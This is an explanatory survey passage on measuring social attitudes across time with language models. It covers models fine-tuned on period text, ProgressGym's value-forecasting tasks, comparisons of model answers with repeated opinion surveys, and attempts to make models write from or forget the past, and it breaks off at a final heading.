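Embeddings can score only words that occur often enough in the text. Language models can answer questions in full sentences, so some researchers have adapted existing models to text from particular periods. For *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025), Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues collected 593 bestselling novels from the 1950s to the 2010s, 64 to 97 per decade. For each decade, they further trained separate copies of Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B on that decade's novels.

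They then asked each copy to complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", 50 times per sentence. GPT-4 sorted the answers by gender, sexual orientation, race or religion. These were some of the results for Llama 3:

| Decade of novels | CEO is a woman | Woman's fiancé(e) is a woman | Mathematician is Black | Muslims blamed for defacing a monument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
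| 1950s | 8% | 2% | 28% | 22% |
| 1960s | 4% | 0% | 26% | 34% |
| 1970s | 8% | 0% | 28% | 18% |
| 1980s | 4% | 0% | 22% | 36% |
| 1990s | 12% | 6% | 28% | 26% |
| 2000s | 12% | 10% | 14% | 38% |
| 2010s | 22% | 12% | 6% | 48% |

Madhusudan and colleagues link the rise in female CEOs during the 1990s to third-wave feminism, and the rise in hostile answers about Muslims during the 2000s to the attacks of September 11, 2001. But with 50 answers per cell, the count for female CEOs rose from two to six, and the count of hostile answers about Muslims rose from 13 to 19. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance, and the copy trained on novels from the 1980s had already given 18 hostile answers about Muslims. The changes over the whole seventy years are larger and more convincing, especially in the answers about Muslims.

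A more basic problem is that all three models had already learned from text written long after the 1950s. In answers from the copy trained on 1950s novels, 28% of the mathematicians were Black and 20% were White. American bestsellers of that decade can hardly have contained more Black mathematicians than White ones, so these answers probably came from what the model had learned before it was trained on the novels.

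Madhusudan and colleagues also applied Garg and colleagues' approach to their set of 1950s novels. It gave no result for "CEO" or "top student" because those terms did not occur in the books. Their own method did give answers, which they present as an advantage. But if the novels never mentioned a CEO, the answers about CEOs must have come at least partly from something else the model had learned.

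They argue that the novels are mainly responsible for the biases, because the three models gave similar answers after training, with women making up between 69% and 73% of the nurses in all three. But models that learned from much the same web text could well have given similar answers about nurses without being trained on the novels. The differences between decades are better evidence, because all seven copies of a model had the same starting point, so any difference not due to chance must come from the novels.

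Even a real difference could mislead. Fine-tuning a model on novels from the 1950s might lead it to draw on what it had already learned about the decade, just as training on archaic bird names led a model to describe the nineteenth-century United States. The fine-tuned model's answers would then repeat later writers' ideas about the 1950s, even though the novels came from the decade itself.

In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested directly for this kind of leakage. They further trained Llama 3 8B on text from five periods between 1750 and 1940, with 10 million tokens per period. They then had the models fill in a missing word in sentences using meanings that the Oxford English Dictionary dates to a particular year. A model that reflected only its own period should do badly on meanings that appeared later. To avoid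 penalising models that were better at the task overall, Fittschen and colleagues divided the success rate on later meanings by the rate on existing ones.

The models fine-tuned on historical text did much too well on meanings that arose later. The one trained on text from 1750 to 1820 gave "pound" as the most likely answer in a sentence that used the word in a sense connected with cars. Small models trained from scratch on the same text showed far less knowledge of later meanings, although they were less fluent. They sometimes got a later meaning right, but usually when the rest of the sentence made the answer obvious, as when "gold" appeared before the missing word "silver".

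### ProgressGym

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned models on text from a much longer period and used them to forecast values. Qiu and colleagues worry that AI systems trained on present-day preferences will reinforce today's moral errors, a risk they call value lock-in. Past societies gave up once widely accepted practices such as slavery. Qiu and colleagues want AI systems to learn how such changes happen so that the systems can keep up with future ones, and call this goal progress alignment.

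ProgressGym uses 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022, almost all of it in English, to build 18 historical models, two for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Each pair comes from continuing to pre-train the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 separately on that century's text. The models were then trained to follow instructions with about 3,000 questions and answers that GPT-4 had judged free of moral opinions and references to any era.

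Each model answered thousands of multiple-choice questions about moral dilemmas, principles and worldviews, and its answers were combined into 19 scores that describe its values. The cosine between two models' scores measures how similar their values are.

#### How historical the models are

Modern text still influences the historical models. Llama 3 was trained on the present-day web before it was trained on any thirteenth-century text, and Fittschen and colleagues found leakage of modern information in the same 8-billion-parameter model. Qiu and colleagues trained on much more text overall, which may have reduced the leakage, but that training could not remove what the models had already learned.

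Cleaning the text also introduced modern language. Qiu and colleagues used another model, Mistral-7B, to correct scanning errors and translate older English and foreign languages into modern English. They instructed it to stay as close as possible to the original, but a present-day model still had to choose modern words for medieval ideas, and any softening in its translations would have become part of the "historical" text.

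Some of the dates are also doubtful. One of the published samples, a text about Saint Francis called *The Lady Poverty*, is dated 1269. It is in modern English and includes a transcriber's note about how the file marks italics, so the wording is much more recent, whatever the age of the original work.

The mix of sources also changes from century to century, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. By their figures, legal documents make up about two-thirds of the collection by length, and much of the rest comes from a library of early printed books. They report that religion became much less prominent in the text after the seventeenth century and relate this to the Enlightenment. A shift from sermons to court decisions would produce a similar decline even if people's faith had not changed.

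The models' answers give some idea of how well the training worked. When asked how God and the king are related, the larger thirteenth-century model answered that "in many monarchies" people regard the king as God's representative. This reads more like an encyclopedia entry comparing monarchies than the view of someone living under one. A single answer proves little, but Qiu and colleagues wrote that their own tests suggested the models had "limited ability" to reflect historical trends in values.

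On questions about worldviews, models from distant centuries tended to differ more than models from neighbouring ones, as one would expect if the training had worked. On questions about basic moral principles, the models for all nine centuries gave similar answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that these principles have been fairly stable throughout history. The answers could also be similar because all nine models started as copies of the same modern model and the training barely affected its morality. The team later trained a second set of models in the hope of capturing historical values better.

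#### Following, predicting and influencing values

ProgressGym uses the historical models as stand-ins for people. In each task, an AI system moves through the centuries one at a time, asks the current century's model which of two answers it prefers to a series of questions, and is then trained on those preferences. The tasks differ in what counts as success:

- In PG-Follow, the system should match the values of the current century. A perfect score is 8.
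- In PG-Predict, it should also come close to the values of later centuries, which count for more than earlier ones. A perfect score is 45.
- In PG-Coevolve, the system also influences the people. At each step, the researchers train a simulated population first on the next century's answers and then on the system's own answers. The score, again out of 45, measures how close the population comes to the values of later centuries.

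Qiu and colleagues tried two kinds of algorithm. A lifelong algorithm simply trains the system on each century's preferences when it gets there. An extrapolative algorithm continues the trend in past preferences and trains the system on the result. Let xₙ be the strength of a preference in century n. The first-order version draws a straight line through the two most recent centuries and extends it by one century:

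x(n+1) = 2xₙ − xₙ₋₁

The second-order version fits a parabola to the last three centuries and extends it by two:

x(n+2) = 6xₙ − 8xₙ₋₁ + 3xₙ₋₂

These formulas follow from the paper's general theorem on polynomial extrapolation. In practice, the algorithm repeats a strong preference up to five times in the training data, so it cannot represent anything stronger.

Both kinds of algorithm can use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. To save money, Qiu and colleagues ran the tests only on the smaller models. The table gives the results for DPO, using the version that carried the system's training over from century to century wherever they tested more than one:

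| Algorithm | Follow (of 8) | Predict (of 45) | Coevolve (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| First-order extrapolation | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

With DPO, extrapolation did slightly worse than simply following, even on the task that rewards prediction. Extrapolation had the best score on PG-Coevolve, but a lifelong algorithm with RLHF came close at 38.65.

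The results for RLHF varied far more. When Qiu and colleagues restarted training from the original model in each century, second-order extrapolation raised the prediction score from 16.84 to 29.49. When they carried the training over from one century to the next, extrapolation lowered the score from 23.25 to 18.07. Repeated training sometimes damaged a system so badly that it could no longer answer questions, and those rounds scored zero. Much of the variation may therefore reflect which systems broke down rather than which ones predicted values well. The researchers describe the results as exploratory and far from conclusive.

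The high PG-Follow scores are also hard to interpret. A score of 7.03 means an average similarity of 0.88, but if all the historical models resemble each other, a system that never changed might do nearly as well. The published table includes no such system for comparison.

PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve also treat whatever values came later as the goal. Qiu and colleagues call their approach value-neutral because it assumes nothing about the direction of progress. But if values had become worse in the last century of the data, a system would lose points for resisting the change. They also acknowledge that extrapolation can strengthen or weaken answers to existing questions but cannot produce a new moral concept, and new concepts seem to have driven much of past moral change.

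### Why a flattened past gives a timid forecast

If the historical models understate how much values changed, forecasts based on them will understate future change too. Let x be the true approval of some practice in a given century, and let b be the approval that the original modern model would report. Suppose that training on the century's text moves the model only a fraction λ of the way from b to x. The model's answer is then

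y = b + λ(x − b)

Suppose that approval was really 20%, 40% and 60% in three successive centuries, that b is 60%, and that λ is 0.25. The models would report 50%, 55% and 60%. Extending the straight line by a century gives very different forecasts:

- From the true values: 2 × 60 − 40 = 80
- From the models' answers: 2 × 60 − 55 = 65

The models give the right figure for the latest century, so checking them against present-day surveys would reveal no error. Yet they predict a rise of 5 points instead of 20. In general, the predicted change is λ times the correct change. This also holds for the second-order formula, because its weights add up to 1.

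If the data understate a trend, extrapolation understates it in proportion, but it magnifies random errors. With the same answers, the second-order formula predicts 6 × 60 − 8 × 55 + 3 × 50 = 70, a rise of 10 points over two centuries. If the middle answer were 58% instead of 55%, the formula would predict 46%, a fall of 14 points. This may be one reason simple following did so well in ProgressGym, though the published scores are not enough to confirm it.

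A forecast can also predict too much change. If training on old text mainly leads a model to repeat retellings that exaggerate the past's contrast with the present, λ will in effect be greater than 1. Researchers could estimate λ by comparing a model's answers with old opinion polls, but in a series of nine models, one per century, they could check only the last two this way.

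## What models say about attitudes in surveyed countries, past and present

In the forecasting example above, λ was the fraction of a real change that a model's answers reproduce. Researchers can measure something very close to λ for recent decades, because repeated surveys record how much attitudes changed. Two studies from autumn 2026 did this with present-day models that had no extra training on old text. Daryani and colleagues compared four models with surveys in 40 countries, and Saha and colleagues compared six with surveys in 72. Both found that models often describe a country's attitudes at one point in time fairly well, but reproduce only part of the larger changes.

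### Comparing a model's answer with a survey

In both studies, the model estimates how a population would answer a question rather than answering it itself. In one prompt, Daryani and colleagues tell the model to consider adults living in Argentina in 2017, give it a survey question about whether homosexuality can be justified, and ask for the probability of each answer on the ten-point scale. Earlier research had found that asking for the whole distribution at once gives more accurate results than having the model play one respondent at a time and counting the answers.

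The surveys come from two programmes. The World Values Survey has run seven waves around the world since 1981. The International Social Survey Programme covers one topic a year, such as religion or the family, and repeats each topic about once a decade. Saha and colleagues took 408 questions from surveys dated 1985 to 2022 and built 10,360 pairs, each with the same question in the same country in an earlier and a later year.

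To compare two response distributions, they used the normalised Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance that people would have to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other, as a fraction of the scale's length. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if everybody moves from one end of the scale to the other. One of their pairs asked Bangladeshis whether army rule is a good or bad way to govern the country:

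| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 75.6 percentage points. The scale is three steps long, so the distance is 0.756 / 3, or about 0.25. In general, for K evenly spaced answers,

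W(p, q) = Σⱼ |F_p(j) − F_q(j)| / (K − 1)

where F_p(j) is the share of people in distribution p who chose answer j or an earlier one.

"Very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a test based only on the most common answer would have missed this change. Among the pairs whose distributions had shifted, 68% kept the same most common answer.

Saha and colleagues called a pair stable if its two surveys were no more than 0.03 apart, a difference that sampling alone could produce. They counted shifts of 0.03 to 0.10 as moderate, 0.10 to 0.20 as strong, and 0.20 or more as very strong. On a five-point scale, a distance of 0.10 is equivalent to 40% of people moving one point.

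Daryani and colleagues instead combined ten questions from the World Values Survey into two scores. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and covers religion, obedience and national pride, among other topics. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, trust and political participation. Each country's two scores give its position on a map, which changes from one survey to the next. The study used surveys from 1999 to 2023 and included only countries with at least three surveys. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

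The two measures can give different results. If a country becomes more tolerant of homosexuality but less trusting, its self-expression score may hardly change, while both changes would appear in the separate distributions. However, the map is less affected when a model misinterprets a single question.

### Recent positions and past changes

When a prompt named a country but no year, the models placed it fairly close to its latest surveyed position, with average errors of 0.15 to 0.24 units. When the prompt named no country either, the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units away from the countries' positions. The models have therefore learned a good deal about how countries differ. The average error still varied widely by country, from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand.

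To measure change, Daryani and colleagues asked about each country in each survey year and compared how far the model moved it with how far it had really moved. The clearest results come from ten countries, including Germany, Brazil and Turkey, whose values moved in a fairly constant direction. The table gives the median share of the change that each model reproduced in these countries:

| Model | Average distance from latest survey | Share of change reproduced |
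|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 0.68 |

Qwen was the least accurate about the present but reproduced the most change, so accuracy about the present does not reliably indicate accuracy about change. Across all 36 countries that had moved noticeably, the median shares were higher, between about 0.6 and 0.9, and the shortfall was no longer statistically significant for Gemini and Qwen. But many of those countries changed direction. A country that moves away from its starting point and then partly back shows little overall change, which a model can match without following the country's path.

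Saha and colleagues found a similar shortfall in single questions. They divided the distance between a model's two answers by the distance between the two surveys. These are the ranges across their six models:

| Observed shift | Identical answers for both years | Median share of change, where answers differed | Both answers within 0.10 of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 16–56% | 0.60–0.95 | 44–66% |
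| Strong | 12–46% | 0.38–0.50 | 23–37% |
| Very strong | 10–33% | 0.26–0.40 | 10–20% |

Part of the fall in the third column comes from the measure itself, which divides by the observed shift. If a model's answers always differed by the same amount, its share would fall as the real shift grew. But a median of half or less for strong shifts is still a large shortfall, and it excludes cases where the model gave the same answer twice.

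The last column needs a similar caution, because a model that ignored the year would almost always fail on very strong shifts. If two surveys are more than 0.20 apart, no single answer can be within 0.10 of both. The models' rate of 10% to 20% is low, but it shows that they sometimes distinguish the years when the difference is large. For moderate shifts, using a model's undated answer for both years would have been accurate more often than using its two dated answers.

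Saha and colleagues also checked which year's survey each of a model's answers was closer to. For 80% to 87% of the pairs that had shifted, both answers were closer to the same year's survey. Each answer was closer to the survey from its own year in only 9% to 15% of pairs. A model that ignores dates could produce this result, but so could a model with a constant error. Suppose approval rose from 40% to 50%, and a model put it at 60% and then 70%. The model would have reproduced the whole change, yet both of its answers would be closer to the later survey. The share of change reproduced is therefore better evidence of temporal flattening.

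Models' answers also show changes that did not happen. In 30% to 36% of the stable pairs, a model's two answers were more than 0.03 apart. In Daryani and colleagues' study, every model showed more change than the surveys did in the four countries that had changed very little. On one question about the importance of religion, Llama-3.3-70B underestimated the change in the United States, showed no change in Australia, got the direction wrong in India and overestimated the change in South Korea. Temporal flattening thus describes how models handle large changes well, but it doesn't mean that they give a fixed answer for each country.

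### Timing and reversals

The models' overall movement was broadly in the right direction (less than 90 degrees off) for 83% to 92% of the countries in Daryani and colleagues' sample that had moved. Most countries in the sample moved toward secular and self-expression values, so a model could get the direction right by assuming that every society becomes more liberal, without knowing anything about a particular country.

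A permutation test separates this general expectation from information about when a country changed. The researchers divided each model's path into steps between surveys and measured how closely each step matched the country's real step over the same years, using the cosine of the angle between them. They then shuffled the model's steps, so that its movement from 2005 to 2012, for example, might be compared with the country's from 2012 to 2017. Shuffling keeps the general drift but destroys the timing. If the steps match no better in the correct order than after shuffling, the test gives no evidence that the model's path reflects when the change happened.

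Gemini's steps matched better in the correct order than when shuffled, by an average of 0.12. Claude's advantage was 0.09 and only just significant, while GPT and Qwen had no significant advantage. Most countries had only three surveys, which gives two steps that can only be shuffled by swapping them. In the 14 countries with four surveys, the advantages were larger, and GPT's also became significant. Only Gemini's result held up in every version of the test. Qwen had moved countries the furthest, but no version of the test showed that its steps matched the timing of the real changes.

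Reversals are a harder test because a general expectation of progress gives the wrong answer. Values in six countries (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe) moved one way and then turned sharply back. Four models were tested, and they made a sharp turn, of at least 120 degrees, at the right point in seven of the 24 combinations of model and country. Steps in random directions would have produced about eight such turns.

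In only four of the seven cases, the model's answers also covered at least half the real distance around the turn: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. Claude's answers for Zimbabwe turned at the right point but covered just 19% of the distance. Six countries are too few to rank the models, and four successes could be luck. But the results suggest that a user who asked one of these models about such a country would usually get a description of steady change.

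### What naming a year adds

Models respond much more to the name of a country than to a year. In Daryani and colleagues' study, naming the country brought the answer 0.32 to 0.38 units closer to the latest survey. Adding the year of that survey changed the average distance by less than 0.01. The researchers point out that the year could bring little improvement, since a question without one already suggests the present.

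Saha and colleagues' test is more informative because it also covers the earlier survey in each pair. They compared each model's answers with and without a year in the prompt to see which were closer to that year's survey. Adding the year brought 20% to 44% of answers closer to the survey and moved 25% to 44% further away, depending on the model and on whether the year was the earlier or the later one. The average benefit was close to zero for every model. In many cases, adding a year didn't change the answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave an identical answer 54% of the time when the prompt named the later year.

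The exception was questions with very strong shifts, where naming the earlier year moved the answers of all six models closer to the survey, by 0.03 to 0.05 on average. This adjustment was far too small, at less than a quarter of the smallest shift in the category. Naming the later year still made almost no difference.

The language of a prompt also works well as a cue to place. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) tested prompts in eight languages other than English. Asking in a country's own language usually brought the answers closer to opinion there, even when the prompt already named the country. A user cannot indicate the year this way, because people in 1999 and 2022 wrote in much the same language. Writing styles differ more between older periods, and prompts that imitate a period's style might work better than prompts that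 only name the year.

### Where models track change best

The models reproduced changes in private life better than changes in politics. For strong and very strong shifts in the International Social Survey Programme, they were accurate about both years in 40% of the pairs on family and gender roles, compared with 20% of those on social inequality. For shifts of that size in the World Values Survey, they were accurate about both years in only 17% of the pairs on democracy and political engagement. The models got the direction of change right in 94% of the strongly shifted pairs on family and gender roles, but in only about half of those on democracy and political engagement, and likewise on inequality and work.

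A likely reason for this is that attitudes to family life have tended to move in the same direction in many countries, so a general expectation of liberalisation usually gives the right answer. Attitudes to government are less predictable. In Bangladesh, for instance, the share of people who considered army rule very or fairly good rose from 7% to 39%. Lack of knowledge about democracy seems a less likely explanation, because when attitudes to democracy were stable, the models were accurate about both years in 71% of pairs, nearly the best result for any World Values Survey topic.

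Changes in family life are also a popular subject for later writers, who often contrast the present with a more restrictive past. Saha and colleagues report that for strong and very strong shifts, the models reproduced between a third and two-thirds of the change in every topic. If the models had learned an exaggerated version of that contrast, they should have overstated the change. Retellings that stress contrast may have helped the models get the direction of change right, but they did not lead the models to exaggerate large changes in general.

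The gap between regions also widened when attitudes changed. For stable World Values Survey pairs, the models were 71% to 73% accurate for Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. For strong and very strong shifts, accuracy fell to 35% in Western countries, 19% in sub-Saharan Africa, and 16% in both the Middle East and North Africa and South and Southeast Asia. Differences in the size of the shifts do not seem to explain most of this gap. The gap was much smaller in the International Social Survey Programme, where accuracy was 30% for Western countries and 23% to 29% for the other regions with enough data.

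A model can score equally well on two countries in a test based on one year's survey, and still be much worse at describing the past of one of them. This could be because there is less text about earlier decades in some countries, or because the changes in some countries were harder to predict. Surveys on politics may also be harder to interpret in countries where criticizing the government is risky, because people's answers can change when their private opinions have not.

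### Which year an undated answer describes

People often ask about a country's attitudes without giving a year, and they presumably want to know about the present. Daryani and colleagues compared each undated answer with all the surveys of the same country and found the closest one. On average, the closest survey was several years older than the latest:

| Model | Average lag | Median lag | Latest survey closest | Overstatement of self-expression |
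|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | 0 | 56% | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | 0 | 58% | 0.118 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 5.5 years | 42% | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 6.0 years | 36% | 0.043 |

Saha and colleagues got a similar result for single questions. The latest survey was the closest match for 46% to 48% of the undated answers, and an earlier one was closer for the rest.

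These figures suggest that models are out of date, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The lag is measured back from the latest survey, so errors can push it above zero but never below. Suppose a country held surveys in 2006, 2012 and 2018, and a model's answers were so inaccurate that each survey was equally likely to be the closest match. The average lag would be (0 + 6 + 12) / 3 = 6 years, even though the model had no tendency toward the past.

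Random matching is therefore the right comparison. Of the 36 countries in the lag calculation, 22 had three surveys and 14 had four, so the latest survey would be the closest by chance about 30% of the time. It was the closest more often than that for all four models, though only narrowly for Claude. Saha and colleagues made the same comparison for Llama-3.3-70B. Where there were only two surveys, the later one was closer in 55% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Where there were three or more, the latest was the closest in 36% of cases, compared with 31% by chance.

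Undated answers thus lean slightly toward recent surveys but often resemble older ones. This helps reconcile the reported lag with Liu and colleagues' finding that models agree best with recent opinion. They compared models with the last three waves of the World Values Survey on 75 questions common to all three, and average agreement was highest for the latest wave.

A model can be closer on average to the latest survey even when it is closer to the previous one in most countries. For example, a model might be 0.10 away from the latest survey and 0.20 away from the previous one in one country, but 0.16 and 0.14 away in each of two others. Its average distance would be 0.14 from the latest survey and 0.16 from the previous one. In Daryani and colleagues' averages, all four models are closer to the latest survey, but the difference for Claude is tiny, at 0.180 compared with 0.184 for the previous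 survey.

The methods also differed. Liu and colleagues used prompts that named neither a country nor a year and asked how humans in general might respond. They also chose which countries to compare according to how well each model matched them in the latest wave. This favored the latest wave, because a country that a model happened to fit well in that wave was more likely to be included.

### Possible reasons for the errors

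When a question doesn't specify a year, older text could pull a model's answer toward the past. Web crawls keep collecting outdated pages, and people have had longer to write about the results of older surveys than about the latest ones. This could explain a lag of a few years, but nobody has tested it by changing the dates of the training text.

Outdated information also cannot be the whole explanation. Most countries in the sample had moved toward self-expression values, so a model that was only out of date should place them too low on that scale, but three of the four models placed them too high. This error may even have hidden a lag in Qwen, which overstated self-expression most, because scoring these countries too high would bring an outdated answer closer to the latest survey.

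On the same study's other scale, Claude, Gemini and GPT placed countries slightly too far toward traditional values, and only Qwen placed them too far toward secular ones. The overstatement on the first scale is therefore not a general bias toward progressive answers.

Post-training is one possible source of the overstatement. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) used questions from international opinion surveys to compare nine open models at different stages of training. The models agreed more with Nigerian opinion than with American opinion before training on human preferences, but more with American opinion afterwards. Agreement with American opinion also rose relative to agreement with Jordanian and Chinese opinion. This shift could lead models to overstate how tolerant and trusting people in other countries are.

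Liu and colleagues suggest that the influence of present-day raters may also explain why models match recent opinion best. They also mention the growth of mobile internet and social media, which produced more text in recent years. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and one that did would need to ask a base model and its assistant version about the same countries in several survey years. The 2024 comparison of training stages did not cover different years, and the two 2026 studies that compared years tested only finished assistants.

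Retrospective text could explain the temporal flattening, but so could a static picture of each country or a shortage of older text. These studies measure the size of the errors but don't trace them to a cause. They also cover a period when the web existed or was about to, so the models had a good deal of text written at the time. Results for 1999 are therefore little evidence of how well the same models would describe 1966 or 1890.

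### Models trained on survey answers

Another approach is to train a model directly on survey data. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023), an early example, uses the General Social Survey to estimate American opinion in years when the survey left out a question. Its data cover 68,846 people and 3,699 questions from 1972 to 2021.

The system represents each question, respondent and survey year as a list of 50 numbers. An existing language model, Alpaca-7B, supplies the starting point for the questions, so questions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The numbers for respondents and years start random, and training adjusts them to fit the survey answers. Further layers combine the three lists into the probability that a given person in a given year would agree. Averaging these probabilities over respondents, with weights that make the sample representative, gives an estimate for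 the whole population.

To test the system, Kim and Lee hid all the answers to a question in a given year and had it predict the share of people who agreed. Its estimate was within 5 percentage points of the real figure 74% of the time. When they hid a question in every year, so that it was new to the system, the rate fell to 17.5%.

Their best-known example is same-sex marriage. The version of the question they used appears in the survey only from 2006 to 2018, so the system had to estimate earlier opinion from later answers and from other questions. Its estimates closely followed the gradual rise in support that other organisations' polls had recorded since 1992. Across many questions, the estimates for missing years differed from outside polls by an average of 12 percentage points, about as much as the General Social Survey differed from outside polls in years when both included the same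 question.

This is much better than prompting a general-purpose model with a year, but only part of the improvement comes from the language model. Kim and Lee measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Shuffling the numbers for the survey years lowered the score only from 0.857 to 0.849, while shuffling the respondents lowered it to 0.720. The system therefore seems to learn about a period mainly from the other answers people gave at the time, which reflect the attitudes of that period.

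For questions with several years of data, a simple trend line did slightly better than the system, with an average error of 3.0 percentage points compared with 3.8. The system did better on questions that appeared in only one or two years of the training data, where a trend line is unreliable or impossible to draw.

Later researchers have trained language models directly on survey results. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) review this research and report that such training brings a model's predicted distributions closer to those of real groups. Their own experiment suggests that waiting for better general-purpose models may not be enough. They had 47 models answer as the respondents to a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. In five of ten product lines, the newest release matched the real answers less well than an earlier one, and it wasn't clearly better in any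 of the ten. The survey was about work and took place only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether newer models describe change over time better.

Training on surveys also works only as far back as the surveys go. Kim and Lee could estimate support for same-sex marriage in the 1970s because thousands of Americans had answered other survey questions at the time, but no such answers exist for the 1890s.

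## Asking a present-day model to speak from the past

To check what models have learned about periods without surveys, researchers can ask a model to write or judge as someone of the time would, then compare the result with surviving texts. Casual users make similar requests, but a student who asks a chatbot what Victorians thought about poverty has no easy way to check the answer.

Researchers have tried to make present-day models speak from the past by describing the period in the prompt, fine-tuning on period text, and marking each training document with its date.

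### Prompting for period prose

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) first tested prompting. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a paragraph from a book published between 1905 and 1914, told it the year, and asked it to continue in the same style. In some trials they supplied 20 examples instead of one. They then estimated the date of each continuation with a smaller model they had trained on dated American texts.

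They compared these estimates with the estimates for authentic passages using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with the average M = (P + Q) / 2, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Au Yeung and Jatowt used to compare news topics. The result is zero if the distributions are identical.

GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with 20, so extra examples did not help. Its continuations looked most like text from the twenty-first century. GPT-1914, a much smaller model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, did much better, scoring 0.006, although its prose was less coherent. When a passage broke off at the use of cold light in photography, GPT-4o wrote that cold light had "revolutionized the approach to capturing images" and then turned to wildlife photography, while GPT-1914 wrote about collodion and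 gelatine plates.

Newer models are far better at speaking from the past. In *Chronologic*, a benchmark that Underwood, Nelson, Wilkens and four colleagues published in September 2026, GPT-4o's answers looked 79 years too modern on average, while GPT-6 Astra's were 4 years off. Both models received only a description of the context, so the best models can now write in a period's style from a prompt.

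A prompt can also help a model predict old text. *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (Levchenko, 2026) measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on 732 Italian sentences from 1610 to 1689. For a small Qwen model, the originals had on average 2.4 times the perplexity of modernised versions. A one-line prompt identifying the text as seventeenth-century Italian cut the perplexity of the originals by 58%. Levchenko did not test a prompt naming the wrong century, so some of the gain may have come from putting any Italian before a short, isolated sentence.

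These results concern vocabulary, spelling and style. Past attitudes seem harder to elicit this way, since Saha and colleagues found that naming a year in questions about survey answers brought no benefit on average.

### Telling a model to forget later events

Some researchers use the prompt to exclude later knowledge, for instance by telling the model to answer as if its training had ended in 2018. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, chose a period-only model for their own research because they consider such instructions unreliable. They cite Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* tested three models on three kinds of question:

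| What the model should forget | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| A later fact | Who is the US president? (cutoff 2022) | 82.5% |
| A later meaning of a word | What does "TikTok" mean? (cutoff about 2010) | 70.0% |
| An event that changed the answer | In what year were the Tokyo Olympics? (cutoff 2018) | 19.2% |

A model with no knowledge after 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics would take place in 2020, because it would not know that the COVID-19 pandemic delayed them until 2021. The figure for word meanings is based on a lenient test, which counted a definition as a success if it moved at all closer to the older meaning.

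Instructing a model to answer from the past leaves its weights unchanged, so they still encode later knowledge. A question about the president points directly to the fact that the model should ignore. The Olympics question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to identify that its usual answer depends on the pandemic and replace that answer with one based on the four-year cycle.

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, did much better on questions like this. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time, compared with 13% to 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o.

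Asking an ordinary model to think step by step is not a good substitute. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* that step-by-step prompting lowered GPT-4o's success on a filtered set of the same questions from 51% to 25%. They suspect that the extra steps led the model to recall later facts. GPT-4o did better, at 66%, when it first restated its cutoff in a sentence and then recalled a relevant fact with its date.

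Asai and colleagues also asked Llama-3.3-70B whether 900 events from the thirteenth century onward had ever happened, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event. The same two steps raised its success rate from 72% to 90%, so it still acknowledged about one event in ten when it should not have, even though the questions named the events.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares forecasts from models told to forget an outcome with forecasts from models that never learned it. The models told to forget still made better forecasts, and structured reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it. Their knowledge of the outcome evidently influenced their estimates even when they did not state it.

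Questions about attitudes are probably more like the Olympics question than the one about the president. Suppose a user sets a cutoff of 1966 and asks whether King's campaign in Chicago was wise. The question mentions neither his assassination nor the national holiday, but both affected most of what people later wrote about him. To answer as someone in 1966 might have, the model would have to discount that influence on every judgement of King it had learned. These experiments tested facts, words and forecasts, so nobody has yet measured how well models can do this.

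### What readers could still detect after fine-tuning

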